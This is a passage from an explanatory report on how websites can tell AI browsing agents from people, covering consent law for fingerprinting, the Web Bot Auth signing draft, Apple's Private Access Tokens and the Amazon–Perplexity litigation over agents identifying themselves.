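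Companies asked the ICO to exempt the detection of advertising fraud, but the ICO refused, according to its *Key themes*. Fraud prevention can therefore be exempt when it protects a customer's purchase but not when it protects an advertiser from fake clicks. An agent detector that serves both purposes needs consent for the advertising part.

The Council's Omnibus position is slightly more permissive. According to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), it would not require consent for measuring advertisements that match the page's content, or for limiting how often someone sees them. The measurement exemption excludes profiling and data from other sites, so a fingerprint that follows someone across the web would still need consent.

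In California, a site can generally use fingerprint data for advertising until the visitor opts out, if it has disclosed that purpose. Google now permits fingerprinting in its advertising products, though it once said that the practice "subverts user choice and is wrong" (quoted in DLA Piper, *Google's U-turn on device fingerprinting*, 2025).

It is less clear whether a security vendor may use data from one customer's visitors to improve the detector it sells to others. The vendor could argue that this serves the same security purpose, since every customer gets a better detector. But the Working Party prohibits any secondary use of exempt security data, and a visitor to one customer's site hasn't asked for protection on another's.

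## Could signed requests or device attestation replace fingerprinting?

A signed request lets an agent prove which service it belongs to, while device attestation lets a visitor prove they are using a genuine phone or computer. Both can reduce how much fingerprinting a site needs to do. But a site can't use either to determine whether a visitor who offers no proof is a person or an agent.

### How Web Bot Auth works

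Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing automated requests. It builds on RFC 9421, a general method for signing web requests that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2024. An agent's operator signs requests with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The current draft, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, works as follows:

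1. The operator publishes its public key at a web address, usually a fixed location on its own domain.
2. The agent chooses which parts of a request to sign. These must include the name or full address of the site it is visiting and the address of the public key. It also signs a creation time and an expiry time.
3. The agent signs those parts with the private key and puts the result in the request's headers.
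4. The site fetches the public key from the address in the request and stores it for later visits.
5. The site checks the signature. If anyone has altered a signed part, the check fails.

How much a signature protects depends on what it covers. If the agent signs only the site's name, the signature works for any page or action on that site until it expires. Someone who obtained a signed request for a shop's front page could attach its signature to an order. The agent can prevent this by also signing the page's path, the type of request and a digest of any data it submits, but the draft doesn't require this. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare recommends about a minute, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*.

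A stolen private key is harder to deal with, because the draft provides no way to cancel a key immediately. The operator can remove the public key from its website, but a site that stores keys for a day could keep accepting the thief's signatures for that long.

### What does a valid signature prove?

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request had the private key for a public key published at the stated address. Meunier and Major point out that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A thief can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, then register another domain if a site blocks the first. Reyzelman (2026) argues similarly in *Intent, Not Identity* that knowing who sent a request doesn't tell a site whether to allow it.

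Even this limited proof fails if a site doesn't check which address each key came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on his own domain and sends a site a properly signed request, so the site stores the key. He then signs a second request with the same key but gives OpenAI's address. If the site looks up the key alone, it will accept the signature and attribute the visit to OpenAI. OpenAI can't detect this, because the site never contacts its server. The draft therefore requires sites to match each key with its address.

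According to the draft, a missing signature does not prove that a visitor is automated or that it is human. Most web requests have no signature.

A signature also doesn't identify the customer behind an agent. Cloudflare has tried to partly address this with a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The effect on privacy depends on whether a customer has a different ID on each site, because sites could use a shared ID to link a person's visits more reliably than with a fingerprint.

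### Which agents sign their requests?

OpenAI's cloud agent, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests during Fayolle and colleagues' experiments, which ran from January to May 2026. Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's desktop browser, Atlas, as not participating in request signing, along with Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern.

One likely reason is that a cloud provider can keep its private key on its own servers. If every customer's copy of Atlas contained the same key, someone could extract it and impersonate OpenAI. OpenAI could sign each request remotely instead, but it would then learn which sites the agent visited. Giving each customer a separate key would avoid both problems but create a new way to track people, and Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individuals. Open-source agents such as Browser Use have a similar problem, since a key in public code wouldn't be secret.

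Evidence from later in 2026 is less systematic but suggests a similar divide. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) says some cloud agents sign their requests, while other agents work inside the customer's own browser and may be indistinguishable from the customer. Not all cloud agents identify themselves, either. In September, Amazon said Meta's Muse didn't do so while browsing Amazon's store.

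The standard is also unfinished. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the draft, which the IETF's working group adopted on 1 September 2026. The group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April. The format has changed, and some agents still send an older version of the header that gives the key's address.

The draft doesn't cover delegation, or how an agent could prove what its user allowed it to do. Work on this is at an earlier stage. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's November meeting, which included an exploratory session on delegation and traceability. She also asks why sites want to identify agents and what that means for the people the agents act for.

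### How Private Access Tokens work

Under Web Bot Auth, agents identify themselves. Private Access Tokens instead let ordinary visitors show that they have a genuine device. Apple introduced the tokens in 2022 for iPhones, iPads and Macs, mainly so that people would see fewer CAPTCHAs.

When a site asks for a token, the device prepares a request and sends it to Apple, which acts as the attester. Apple checks that the device is genuine and its account is in good standing, then passes the request to an issuer, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, which signs it. The device turns the signed request into a token and gives it to the site.

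| Party | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Attester (Apple) | Which device wants a token | Which site the person is visiting |
| Issuer | That Apple has approved some device | Which device it is |
| Website | That the visitor has a valid token | Which device or account it came from |

A blind signature keeps the issuer from recognising the token later. In this example, which uses very small numbers, every result is the remainder after division by 33. The device wants a signature on the number 5. It picks a secret number, 2, calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the issuer the remainder, 7. The issuer signs by raising 7 to its private power, also 7, and gets 28. The device divides 28 by its secret number to get 14, which is the signature on 5. The site checks the signature by raising 14 to the issuer's public power, 3, which gives 5.

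The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the site sees only 5 and 14. A different secret number could have turned some other request into the same token, so the issuer can't tell which request the token came from, even if it also runs the site. Real tokens use numbers with more than 600 digits.

### Why doesn't a genuine device prove that a person is there?

Apple checks the device and the account, not who or what is using them. If an agent operates Safari on its user's Mac, the Mac can get the same token as when the user is browsing. A company could also run agents on racks of real Macs or phones. Meanwhile, a person using Firefox on a Linux laptop can't pass the check, because the laptop isn't an Apple device.

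An attester can limit how many tokens each device gets. With a limit of 100 a day, an attacker who wanted 100,000 tokens a day would need 1,000 devices, which would make bulk abuse expensive. But an agent that made 20 visits a day for its owner would never reach the limit. The tokens are therefore better at slowing large bot operations than at detecting personal agents.

Critics also object that attestation gives device makers too much power, since Apple decides which devices and accounts qualify. Defenders can reply that the underlying standard, Privacy Pass, allows other attesters and lets each site choose which issuers to trust. That limits device makers' power only if sites accept many issuers. A small browser project may have no secure hardware to rely on and little influence over large websites.

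A related objection is that sites could shut out people with old devices or unusual browsers. The usual reply is that a token only lets people skip a CAPTCHA, and anyone without one can still take the CAPTCHA. This is a good answer as long as sites keep offering that option, but the technology doesn't require them to.

The same dispute arose in 2023 over Web Environment Integrity, a Google proposal that would have let sites request a signed statement about a visitor's browser and device. Google suggested withholding the statement from a small share of eligible visitors, so that sites couldn't require it without turning those visitors away. Mozilla opposed the proposal as a threat to people's choice of browser. Google dropped it later that year.

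### Does an agent have to identify itself?

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity could help answer this question in the US but hasn't yet. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had "purposely configured" Comet not to identify its agent (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

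Perplexity argues that an assistant has the same permissions as the user who directs it, so it doesn't need to identify itself separately. Perplexity also has a commercial reason to object to identification. TechCrunch's *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing* notes that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and could block Perplexity's Comet once it identified itself.

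Meunier and Major explain that identifying an agent in a Chromium browser as Chromium may help pages display properly. Comet could therefore keep Chrome's User-Agent string and add a signature whenever its agent is acting. That would meet Amazon's demand for openness but wouldn't address Perplexity's concern about being blocked.

In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop the agent in its Comet browser from shopping on Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted that order on 4 August. It reasoned that the federal anti-hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, that the agent is a tool, and that the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, sent the requests to Amazon (Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026)). A cloud agent might be a harder case, because the provider's machines send its requests.

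The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and it did not decide that agents may stay anonymous. Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in comments he added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a guest post on Goldman's law blog. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the August ruling, but a decision on 10 September left it in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

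Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The main question is now whether a website's terms can require agents to identify themselves or keep out, and whether the site can enforce those terms against the agent's maker as well as the user.

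Amazon blocked Muse that same weekend, without waiting for an answer. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, so Amazon presumably recognised the agent from its network addresses, fingerprint or behaviour.

### Would signing reduce the fingerprinting of people?

Signing and fingerprinting can work together. Willing agents sign their requests, and the site fingerprints only visitors who don't. Meunier and Major expect something similar while sites adopt the standard. They advise sites to run their existing bot checks on requests whose signatures can't be verified.

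This arrangement does little for people's privacy by itself, because people don't sign their requests. In the earlier example, a site had 1,000,000 visits, 2% of them from agents, and its detector caught 99% of agents and wrongly flagged 1% of people. The table shows how the results change if half the agents sign, and then if 60% of people also have device tokens that exempt them from fingerprinting.

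| Visitors who offer proof | People fingerprinted | People wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980,000 | 9,800 | 67% |
| Half of agents | 980,000 | 9,800 | 50% |
| Half of agents and 60% of people | 392,000 | 3,920 | 72% |

When half the agents sign, the site fingerprints as many people as before. Its flags also become less reliable, because agents make up a smaller share of the remaining visitors. Device tokens make a much larger difference, but the last row assumes that no unsigned agent has one. An agent working on its user's own device might well have a token and avoid the check. The only people still fingerprinted would be those whose devices or browsers don't support tokens.

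Signing can replace fingerprinting when a site wants to recognise only agents that cooperate. A publisher could bill AI companies for signed visits without running a fingerprinting script on its readers' devices. An agent might also be able to prove that it should be let in without revealing whose it is. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let sites admit wanted bots and limit their request rates without linking each request to a particular sender.

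For purchases and other important actions, a site can often protect the action instead of identifying the visitor. Loosemore recommends spending limits, a fresh confirmation from the customer, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. These measures work without a fingerprint, whether a person or an agent is clicking.

The combined approach also works only if agents' makers have a reason to sign their requests. If a shop blocks every signed agent but lets most unsigned ones through, makers do better by not signing. The shop would then have to go back to fingerprinting visitors, including its human customers. Signing is more likely to spread if sites give signed agents benefits that unsigned visitors don't get, such as fewer CAPTCHAs or a higher request limit.
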